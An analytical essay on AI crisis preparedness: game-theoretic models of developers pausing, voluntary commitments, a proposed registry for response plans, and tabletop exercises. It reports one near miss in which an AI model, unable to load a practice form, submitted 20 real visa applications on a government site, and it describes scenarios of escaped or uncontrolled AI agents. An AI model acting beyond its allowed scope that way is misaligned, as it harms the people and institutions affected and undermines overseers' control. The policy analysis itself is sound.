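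This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a perfectly honest and detailed plan from B would not change A's decision, because if A is certain that B will hold, A gets its best result by continuing. A would decide differently only if the payoffs changed. A penalty of more than 2 for continuing while the other holds would be enough, which is why proposals for response plans often include bonds or other incentives to honour the plans.

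The change from one game to the other is gradual. If *T* is the payoff for continuing alone, A holds only when *p* is above 5/(15 − *T*). This threshold is 62.5% when *T* is 7, 83% when it is 9 and 100% when it is 10. As *T* grows, a plan has to be more convincing to make A hold, and beyond 10 no plan is convincing enough. Mengesha suggests that transparency may improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments. For decisions about holding back models, that is plausible only while the payoff for continuing alone is small enough.

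It is hard to tell whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow AI development. The signatories said that competitive pressure stopped any one company from slowing down alone. But slowing down alone is a bad choice in both games, so their statement fits either one equally well. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) describes an earlier episode that is also ambiguous. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. That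 may be right, but a developer that preferred to race even if the others paused would have behaved the same way.

The games differ in what a company would do if it knew that its competitors would pause. This probably depends on how long the pause lasts and how quickly others would notice cheating. A company that secretly trains for a year while others wait may gain a decisive lead. If competitors can detect the training within days and resume their own, the gain is much smaller. Monitoring can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which makes disclosure useful again.

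Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied a more detailed model in which two developers race for a large prize. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. A developer that skips them moves *s* times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. For a short race, the model has three zones:

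- If the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers choose safety without any outside pressure.
- If it is below 1 − 1/*s*, taking the risk is better for each developer and for the group.
- Between the two, the group would do better with precautions, but individual developers skip them.

If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, the middle zone runs from 50% to 83%. These figures would be far too permissive for real AI accidents, because a disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk. The top zone disappears as the number of competitors grows, so developers then have less reason to choose safety without outside pressure.

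The researchers then let the developers pledge to act safely. A developer could decline and take risks without punishment, but one that broke a pledge could lose speed as a penalty. Some developers in the model pledged and then cheated. Pledges backed by penalties increased safety in the middle zone without discouraging risks that benefited the group, but they were effective only if the other developer or an outside institution enforced them.

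Many parts of a response plan involve no such temptation. A cloud company and a government agency both want the evidence on a suspect machine to survive, and neither gains by leaving the other unsure whom to call. Disclosing their plans can help them even without penalties, though the same document would do little to stop two developers from racing.

### What experiments have found

Mengesha cites two laboratory studies to support the idea that knowing others' intentions improves cooperation. The more relevant is *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992) by Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross. In one of their games, two anonymous players each chose between a safe option, which paid 800 points whatever the other player did, and a risky one, which paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. A player should therefore take the risk only if the other is more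 than 80% likely to do so, a stricter requirement than 5/8.

Some pairs could not communicate. In others, one or both players first announced what they intended to do, and nothing bound them to it. In the later rounds, pairs reached the better outcome this often:

| Announcements | Both took the risky option |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| From one player | 53% |
| From both players | 91% |

Statements that were free to make and could not be enforced still changed behaviour a great deal, and they worked much better when both players made them. When only one player made a statement, that player could not be sure the other believed it.

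The result does not extend to every game. In another set of games, the players had an extra option that rewarded mutual cooperation, but either player could gain by abandoning it. Announcements by both players did not always reduce coordination failures in those games. The 91% also comes from a game in which the safe option paid 800 whatever the other player did, so a player who chose it had nothing to gain by misleading the other. In the first game above, a developer that continues gets 7 if the other holds and 5 otherwise, so it has a reason to mislead.

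The other study, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, put students in groups of ten. Each student had 20 chips, half worth 10 cents and half worth €1, and could pay them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool returned five cents to each member. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In others, it was a random number from a range everybody knew, which was 145 to 155 at its narrowest and 100 to 200 at its widest.

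The width of the range determines how much one more chip is worth. When the range is 10 chips wide, an extra chip within it lowers the probability of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the person paying. Even an expensive chip costs only 95 cents after its five-cent return, so paying makes sense. When the range is 100 chips wide, the same chip is worth only 15 cents. Paying breaks even when the range is about 16 chips wide. Behaviour changed around this point much as the theory predicted, with groups often avoiding disaster when uncertainty was low and almost always failing when it was high.

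Mengesha reads this as evidence that uncertainty about how others will respond destroys cooperation. That goes further than the experiment, which varied uncertainty about the threshold. The players could also propose a group target and pledge contributions before they paid, but these pledges did not restore cooperation in groups facing a wide range of possible thresholds. The experiment therefore supports the case for better tests of dangerous capabilities at least as strongly as it supports exchanging plans. Anthropic's ambiguous biology results resemble the wide range because they let each company tell itself that its restraint would probably make no difference.

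Neither study is much evidence of how often real companies would cooperate. The players acted for themselves, the sums were small, and everybody knew the payoffs. A developer does not know how much its competitor values a three-month lead, and a new chief executive may abandon a company's plan. Companies also have advantages that the anonymous students lacked, because they meet repeatedly, have reputations to protect and can ask questions about a plan. It seems safe to assume that the effects would be in the same direction for companies, but not that the percentages would be the same.

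Some industry evidence suggests that one company's published plan can influence others. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later introduced comparable filters against help with biological weapons. But publishing a similar document is much easier than holding back a model, so this is weak evidence about whether one company's plan would lead another to do so.

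### Programs that read each other

Full disclosure would let each side read exactly how the other will decide. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this case in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a computer program that chooses for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing.

This can solve even the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 12. Suppose both developers submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold. Otherwise, continue." The programs match, so both developers hold and get 10 each. If A secretly changes its program to continue, the programs no longer match, so B's program also continues and A gets 5. Neither developer can gain by changing its program.

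Disclosure works here, although it failed before, because each side reads the program that will make the other side's decision. A company's response plan doesn't determine what the company does, since executives can read it in an emergency and still do something else.

*Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, 2022) examines further difficulties, and treats companies that read one another's bylaws as a related case. If each program requires the other's code to match its own exactly, two programs with the same intentions but slightly different code will fail to cooperate. Letting each program simulate the other leads to an endless loop, because A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on.

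Each program could instead look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. If each continues unless it can prove that the other will hold, both hold, even though this rule looks suspicious. If each holds unless it can prove that the other will continue, both continue, even though this rule looks more trusting.

The second result follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. If there were a proof that both programs continue, each would find it and continue, making the statement true. By the theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement itself. So the programs, given enough time to search, find the proof and continue.

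Managers do not make decisions by searching for proofs, so this trap does not apply to companies. But two conditional plans can interact in ways that neither side expected, even when both plans are honest and complete. Someone has to work through the plans together, because reading each one separately may not reveal these interactions.

### When disclosure makes things worse

Knowing another developer's plan can also be a reason to stop cooperating. In the earlier assurance game with a payoff of 7, if A believes there is a 70% chance that B will hold, A holds. If B then discloses its plan and A learns that the true chance is 40%, holding is worth 4 to A and continuing is worth 5.8, so A continues.

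A has made a better decision for itself, but the two developers together are worse off. If A had kept holding without knowing B's plan, the expected payoffs would have been 4 for A and 8.2 for B, a total of 12.2. After disclosure they are 5.8 for A and 3 for B, a total of 8.8. The public has also lost the only developer that was going to hold. Anyone who favours exchanging plans has to accept that some plans will discourage other developers from holding.

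Discouraging news may still be useful in the longer term. If regulators learn that B would probably continue, they have time to put pressure on B or prepare for the consequences. A's mistaken optimism would have protected the public only until A found out the truth, possibly in the middle of a crisis.

Exchanging plans can also lead to free-riding. Suppose that keeping a team on standby to trace escaped models costs 3 and gives every developer a benefit worth 10. A developer that reads that a competitor will pay for the team can save 3 and still get the 10. This is efficient if one team is enough, but if that team might fail, the developers have given up a useful backup. Each developer also has an incentive to announce early that it will not provide the team, in the hope that another will feel obliged to. An exchange would therefore need a way to assign such tasks as well as share plans.

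### When to believe a plan

All the examples so far assume that actors state their plans honestly. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it, and a response plan can easily fit that description.

Suppose B waits for proof and has only a 20% chance of holding. If B admits this, A continues and B's expected payoff is 4. If B pretends to act on suspicion and A believes it, A holds and B's expected payoff rises to 7.6. The developer least likely to hold therefore has a strong reason to claim the same plan as a cautious one. If A suspects this, the cautious developer's honest plan loses its value too.

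The game theorist Robert Aumann made a more general version of this point in 1990. A developer that intends to continue still prefers the other to hold, so it would promise to hold whatever its intentions, and the other learns nothing from the promise. One reply is that a developer whose promise is believed does best by keeping it (10 rather than 7). Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in an experiment published in 2000 and found that announcements still helped players coordinate if players made them before choosing what to do. The reply fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because there a developer gains by betraying the other's trust.

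Mengesha expects that standardised, time-stamped filings would curb cheap talk. A time stamp would prevent a company from quietly rewriting its plan after an incident, and a standard form would make evasions easier to spot. But a visible breach harms the company only if customers, staff, regulators or competitors then treat the company differently. Mengesha also concedes that companies might file detailed responses that they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out.

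#### The White House commitments

Whether companies kept past promises gives some idea of how much to trust new ones. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and sharing information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had satisfied them.

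The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple, which had signed last, lowest at 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is higher than its scores for individual companies allow.)

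The information-sharing scores are the most relevant to response plans. All sixteen companies belonged to an information-sharing forum, but only seven could point to one that shared information about risks. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The study establishes that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its promises. It does not show that companies broke 47% of them, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A company may also have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The commitments were vague, and two researchers scoring the same company on the same indicator initially disagreed about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of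 success. A response plan with named decision-makers and deadlines would partly do this, since an observer can check whether somebody acted within an hour.

#### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained one of the strongest promises in the industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

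For more than two years, Anthropic's record on the policy was fairly good. It activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 because the policy called for them. It also admitted smaller failures. A 2024 review found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. It cited the danger of stopping while less careful companies continued, its own ambiguous thresholds, and a political climate that had turned against regulation. It also doubted that a single company could meet the requirements for the most capable models, pointing to a report by the research institute RAND which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept the promise in name by setting easy standards, but that this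 would have undermined the promise's purpose. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

In terms of the assurance game, Anthropic had promised to hold regardless of what others did, and then decided that it was too likely to be holding alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the situation the company feared had not yet arisen, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise under pressure. Competitors and governments did learn that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment before it becomes hard to keep.

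Anthropic withdrew the promise openly and explained why at length, which is better than breaking it in secret. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that walking back a promise still harms a company, even if it had good reasons and never called the promise a hard commitment. If so, companies have some reason to keep such promises, though evidently not enough for Anthropic to keep this one.

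The procedure for changing the policy also matters. Under the February version, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. A government or competitor relying on the old text could therefore get no warning. A notice period of, for example, three months would make a plan more useful to others, even if its author stayed free to change it.

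#### Anthropic's offer to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if there were systems for verifying a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Unlike the company's 2023 promise, this offer depends on competitors, so it fits the assurance game almost exactly. Anthropic would choose to hold if it could be sure enough that the others would too.

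Much of what the offer needs is still missing. Anthropic wants several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way for each to check on the others. It compares this to arms control but considers it harder, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead, which is the same temptation that turned 7 into 12. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which are three of the fields in a response plan, but the offer doesn't specify any of them.

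If every developer promised to stop once the others had already stopped, they might all wait for one another, because nobody would have a reason to go first. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this because each responds to what the other will do. Companies could achieve something similar by agreeing on a common trigger and starting time, if competition law allowed it.

OpenAI initially took a different position. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, the day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules. By late July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that he had discussed with the White House the need to slow development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the employees' petition. This brought the companies closer on the goal, but neither had published a plan stating when it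 would slow down or by how much.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". It still supported a slowdown and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. A competitor that had read only the first essay might expect Anthropic to join a pause. After reading the second, it should expect a slowdown and consider a pause much less likely.

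Anthropic has made its intentions easier to check by committing, without waiting for others, to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and it has begun working with them. An evaluator who can see training as it happens could eventually confirm that a company has slowed down, which can't be confirmed from a published promise alone.

A more direct exchange began in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on this measure and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that companies rarely share such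 data.

One company's disclosure led to another's within weeks, though no law required either. The companies exchanged a measurement that might serve as a trigger, but they did not explain how each would decide what to do once it reached a limit. The measurement also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a developer could make its models considerably more capable while staying within the limit.

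## Filing, comparing and rehearsing plans

When Pachocki and Kaplan exchanged figures, nobody had the job of checking whether their companies' responses would fit together. Mengesha would give that job to a public authority, which would run a Scenario Response Registry to collect response plans from many organisations and compare them before a crisis.

Many industries keep a risk register, which lists known hazards with the likelihood, impact and planned response for each. The new registry would extend this to include plans for kinds of failure that nobody has yet experienced.

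### How the registry would work

The registry would repeat four steps:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members chooses the scenarios and writes the rubric for auditing plans.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans on a standard form, and the registry time-stamps them.
3. The registry's staff compare the plans and suggest improvements.
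4. Exercises and real incidents reveal what the scenarios missed, and the panel updates them.

The public could read the scenarios, while only the authority and the organisations concerned could read the plans.

Mengesha doesn't explain how the staff would compare plans, but a standard form suggests a method. For each step that one organisation needs from another, the staff would look for a matching action in the other's plan and check that it happens in time. In the invented case of the escaped model, the agency needed the machines intact but the cloud provider planned to erase them within an hour, so the staff would find a clash. If nobody had planned to preserve the machines, they would find a gap. They would also look for overlaps, such as two developers relying on the same security firm's investigators, who could not work for both at once.

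Comparing plans could be a lot of work. If 20 organisations each filed plans for 28 scenarios, the registry would hold 560 plans. With 190 pairs of organisations per scenario, there would be 5,320 comparisons. Many pairs would be unrelated, and software could check the simpler fields. But comparing pairs is not always enough. In the escaped-model case, the provider was waiting for the agency's order, the agency for the developer's report, and the developer for its own confirmation. The full delay was visible only when all three plans were compared.

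In Mengesha's outline, the registry can suggest a change but not order one. If the provider still wanted to erase the machines, the other two would at least know about it.

### Choosing scenarios without forecasts

Governments usually choose what to prepare for by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that this works badly for AI because experts disagree so widely about what will happen and when. Ranking can also fail for better-understood risks. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

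Robust decision making, the method Mengesha recommends, starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Planners revise the plan whenever they find a future in which it fails. Suppose an agency is considering eight scenarios and can afford either a tool that traces escaped models on one company's cloud or a duty desk that companies can call at any hour. The tool is better in the scenario the agency thinks most likely but useless in the other seven, while the desk is moderately useful in six of the eight. The agency would buy the tool if it planned around its best forecast, but would probably choose the desk if it wanted to cope with many futures. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, used a simple version of this approach at a workshop in July 2026, where 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations looked for actions worth taking in either of two very different futures.

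The results depend on which scenarios the planners include. Of the 15 National Planning Scenarios that the US government used to decide what capabilities it needed, 12 concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities also leaned toward terrorism. Mengesha acknowledges that the registry's panel could also choose badly, by picking either too narrow a set of scenarios or too many for anyone to prepare for properly.

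#### The August 2026 pilot

Mengesha and four colleagues tried a more systematic way of choosing. They took four classes of threat and described each along three axes, with two options per axis:

| Threat class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Access concentrated or diffuse | Harm tangible or intangible | AI has or has not recursively improved itself |
| Concentration of power | Outcome intended or unintended | Use legitimate or illegitimate | AI acts alone or a human approves |
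| AI and biology | Outcome intended or unintended | Use legitimate or illegitimate | Access concentrated or diffuse |
| AI and cyberattacks | Outcome intended or unintended | Access concentrated or diffuse | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three axes with two options each give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, would be an unintended cyberattack by AI agents acting alone, with access concentrated in one company. A gang that used a freely available model and approved every attack itself would be the opposite on all three axes. The full design has 32 scenarios, but the library contains 28.

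This method makes omissions easier to see, because an empty combination is obvious, but it cannot reveal a missing class or axis. The team preferred threats with clear trigger events or tangible harms, so the library has no obvious place for one of Mengesha's own examples, psychological harm that builds up slowly among users. The team also chose the more severe scenarios when several fitted one combination, which skews the library towards extreme cases.

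The team then rated what a government could do in each scenario. A capability combined an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. Raters asked three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Does the scenario call for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also rated effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is needed, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects. A government more worried about the worst cases could count only capabilities that are irreplaceable in the most severe scenarios.

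Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Coordination between government institutions and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, coordination between institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployment rose to 32%. They suggest that if the ranking stays similar under different rules, a government could start preparing before it decides which risks matter most. But all five rules they compared require a capability to be at least partly effective, so their rankings are bound to agree somewhat.

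In one loss-of-control scenario, raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, which would mean that a government with only some of them might fail completely. The number is high partly because the raters counted a capability as indispensable if other essential measures relied on it.

With 28 scenarios and 65 capabilities, a complete study would have 1,820 combinations to rate, and the pilot covered a fifth of the capabilities. The team members did the rating themselves and say they treat the rankings as tentative. The pilot shows that five people can build a varied library and get usable answers from it in a summer, but not that other experts would give the same answers. It also didn't test the registry itself, because no organisation filed a plan and the ratings cover what a government should be able to do without specifying what would trigger it to act.

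#### Scenarios from real incidents

Checking a library of plans against real incidents can reveal what its designers missed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tests its criteria on ten incidents. One involved a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. The incident met the criteria for escalation, but the evidence came from intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors, not from monitoring AI systems. A registry that only included developers' plans, with triggers based on their own monitoring, could have missed the incident.

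Near misses are useful too. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. None went any further. The panel could ask what each organisation would have done if the form had controlled payments or ambulances.

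Developers could also supply their own scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering that traces how failures of control lead to losses. It suggests that companies share the resulting scenarios with governments, which could use them in response plans and exercises.

### What tabletop exercises have found

In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers talk through their response to an invented crisis. RAND has run a series of these in which ten to sixteen people play the US president's senior security advisers for two hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones and infrastructure, and killed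 26 people in Los Angeles. The players learned one scenario week later that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

The players could not settle on a response before they knew the cause. An attack by China would have been an act of war, and they wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. But if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. So they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a detailed plan made before the crisis, and thought the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. A standard form for response plans should probably include a field for what an organisation will do while the cause is unknown.

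Players in other sessions made judgements that a list of triggers would leave out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. Players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the groups seeking biological weapons. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which suggests that the registry would need plans from health agencies as well as AI companies.

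*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* describes an exercise in which China announced a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, while a US company claimed to have built it already. RAND ran the exercise six times, according to Girven, who works on the series. Players who expected whoever built it first to gain a lasting advantage took riskier options more seriously.

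*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, for large numbers of cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis and spent time debating this instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks.

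Thresholds would have saved the European officials time, but they would not have settled how the American players should treat China. The players needed to work out their trade-offs on that question in advance, which is an argument for including the decision process in a plan.

The published list of participants in the Los Angeles scenario has no category for AI companies, though players in every session concluded that they would need companies to shut down vulnerable systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, did include companies in a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in June 2024, which it organised through its partnership with industry. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts explored how companies and governments could share information about threats. CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, so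 other organisations could learn little from the exercise.

Companies also rehearse without governments. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a large cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress before they write laws in response. This planning might protect the companies from a bad law, but it wouldn't help a power company decide what to disconnect during a cyberattack.

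None of these exercises tested whether people respond better after reading one another's plans. Such a test would be fairly easy to run in RAND's format, since a session takes two hours and players need no preparation. Organisers could randomly assign officials and company staff to 20 groups, give half the groups the relevant plans, and compare how often groups with and without the plans made incompatible decisions. The results would still come from a game, but they would be much more relevant to exchanging plans than the laboratory studies that Mengesha cites.

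### Paying organisations to file good plans

To counter free-riding, Mengesha would reward organisations for filing good plans and penalise them for failing to act on them. Each incentive could backfire.

**Regulatory forbearance** means that a regulator is more lenient with an organisation that files a good plan. A company might then invest in its plan and neglect prevention, while the regulator watched it less closely. Limiting the leniency to the plan itself would be safer. For example, the regulator could promise not to punish a company for admitting a weakness in its plan. This would also address the Frontier Model Forum's worry that companies share less when disclosure exposes them to further duties.

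**Public computing resources** would probably appeal most to small companies and universities. The largest developers have far more computing power of their own, so the offer would least influence the organisations whose plans matter most. If a developer used the reward to train a more capable model, the scheme would also add to the risk it was meant to manage.

**Eligibility for government contracts** is a stronger incentive. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep federal contracts. Shamir and colleagues also found that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to get information from developers. But in the same exercises, the state had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and suffering political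 and economic harm. A government that depends on a supplier may therefore accept a poor plan from it. The incentive also wouldn't affect developers that don't sell to the government.

**Bonds** would make an organisation forfeit money if its declared trigger was met and it failed to act. Suppose pausing would cost a developer $100 million, and the chance of anyone proving it had ignored its trigger is 50%. The developer expects to lose only half the bond by carrying on, so the bond must exceed $200 million to make pausing cheaper. Better monitoring would reduce the amount needed, but the bond gives the developer a reason to hide the evidence.

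A more serious problem is that each organisation writes its own trigger. A developer that expects its trigger to be met once in five years risks its bond ten times as often as one that expects this once in fifty years, so the scheme would cost the more cautious company more. The panel could set minimum triggers for everyone, but these would have to suit very different organisations.

Bonds could also punish good judgement. If new evidence suggested that leaving an escaped model running for an hour would reveal other copies, a developer might still shut it down immediately to avoid losing its bond. Allowing exceptions would fix this but also give companies an excuse for doing nothing. Bonds are probably best kept for simple steps that are nearly always right, such as notifying the other organisations within an hour.

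Mengesha also suggests updating each organisation's score over time. A low score would bring more audits and higher capital requirements, so the company would have to keep more money in reserve. Companies would learn to write plans the scorers liked. Scoring them on unannounced drills would make this harder, because a company with a well-written plan would still score poorly if nobody answered its emergency number.

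### Preparing treaties and emergency powers instead

Under the registry, each organisation would write its own plan. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) propose that governments instead agree on texts and powers in advance. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes strong international rules close to impossible for now. A crisis might change that, they say, so governments should have rules ready to adopt.

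Governments would draft "off-the-shelf" treaties, agreeing on the scope, main obligations and technical terms before an emergency. The treaties would have separate modules, so governments could choose those that suited a particular crisis, and would rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. Crossing a pre-agreed "red line", such as an unacceptable use of AI in designing biological weapons, would trigger specific protocols. The paper's precedent is a US-led draft for phasing down a group of greenhouse gases, which was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

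Each government would also give itself emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. These powers would let it demand data from companies, temporarily restrict their operations and call on international contacts. Judicial limits and transparency rules would guard against misuse.

In the escaped-model case, the provider needed a legal order before it could release its records. The registry could only help people identify that problem, but officials could use these emergency powers to supply an order quickly. They would still need to know that the machines were about to disappear and that the developer wanted them left running, which is the kind of information a response plan contains. Governments could therefore usefully have both the powers and the registry.

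The Chatham House approach also has weaknesses. Automatic powers require somebody to establish that the conditions are met, and the officials in the FlowGPT exercises had no independent way to judge the model. Draft treaties would leave enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty to be settled when governments were ready to approve the treaties. These are probably the hardest matters to agree on, so governments could still spend much of the crisis negotiating.

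A crisis may not bring agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues say that disputes over the origin of COVID-19 and who was to blame hindered cooperation. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" to agreement in advance. Mengesha is less willing to wait until after a disaster to build institutions, though the registry also needs cooperation that companies and governments have not yet offered. On companies, the two proposals are similar. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI companies to agree on flexible, non-binding protocols for who does what in a crisis, but admit that current conditions are highly unfavourable.

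### How the registry could fail

Time stamps and bonds might discourage companies from filing plans for show, but a drill would be a better check. OpenAI's automatic stop failed during an incident in September, and a realistic drill might have revealed the fault earlier. A government could also ask the companies' external auditors to check that the people and tools named in a plan exist. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December.

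Even honest plans can make people overconfident. An agency that reads that a cloud provider will preserve evidence may not bother to draft a legal order, and then discover too late that the provider has changed its system. Mengesha proposes treating plans as material for continued learning and building regular reviews into the registry. Plans could also expire unless their owners had tested them within, say, the past six months. The US planning scenarios show the need for such checks, because a set written in the mid-2000s was still shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

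Whoever chooses the scenarios will strongly influence what everyone prepares for. Companies may try to keep out scenarios that would be expensive or embarrassing, while officials may favour ones that enlarge their own powers. Mengesha proposes an independent panel with rotating members to limit both. Rotation makes long-term influence harder, but it doesn't settle who appoints the members, and many people with the necessary expertise work for the companies. Formal independence may not be enough either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's AI standards centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. Publishing the scenarios and the axes behind them would give outsiders a chance to notice what the panel had left out.

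Many organisations will refuse to take part. Mengesha replies that international arrangements often start small, and suggests beginning with one country, two allies such as the United States and Britain, a group of developers or a single industry. If they all used compatible forms, they could combine their registries later. Even a small registry can help a developer and its main cloud provider fix a clash between their plans, whether or not any competitor joins. It works less well for decisions about holding back a model, because one competitor outside the registry may lead the others to continue. In the second half of the FlowGPT exercises, a freely downloadable model with equivalent capabilities and few safeguards appeared, and the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

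Finally, nobody could force participants to follow their plans. Mengesha replies that a flawed arrangement now is better than a perfect one later. This goes too far, because an imperfect registry could be worse than none if false confidence leads organisations to drop their own precautions. The argument is much stronger for a small registry whose members test their plans regularly and keep their own backups.

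### The minimum version

Mengesha's minimum version consists of a set of scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, a body to review them and regular tabletop exercises. It doesn't require bonds, scores or an international agreement.

A first round could use the eight loss-of-control combinations from the pilot, with one developer, one cloud provider and one government agency. They would file 24 plans in total, few enough for a small team to read the three plans for each scenario side by side. The organisations could then rehearse one scenario, revise their plans and try another a few months later.

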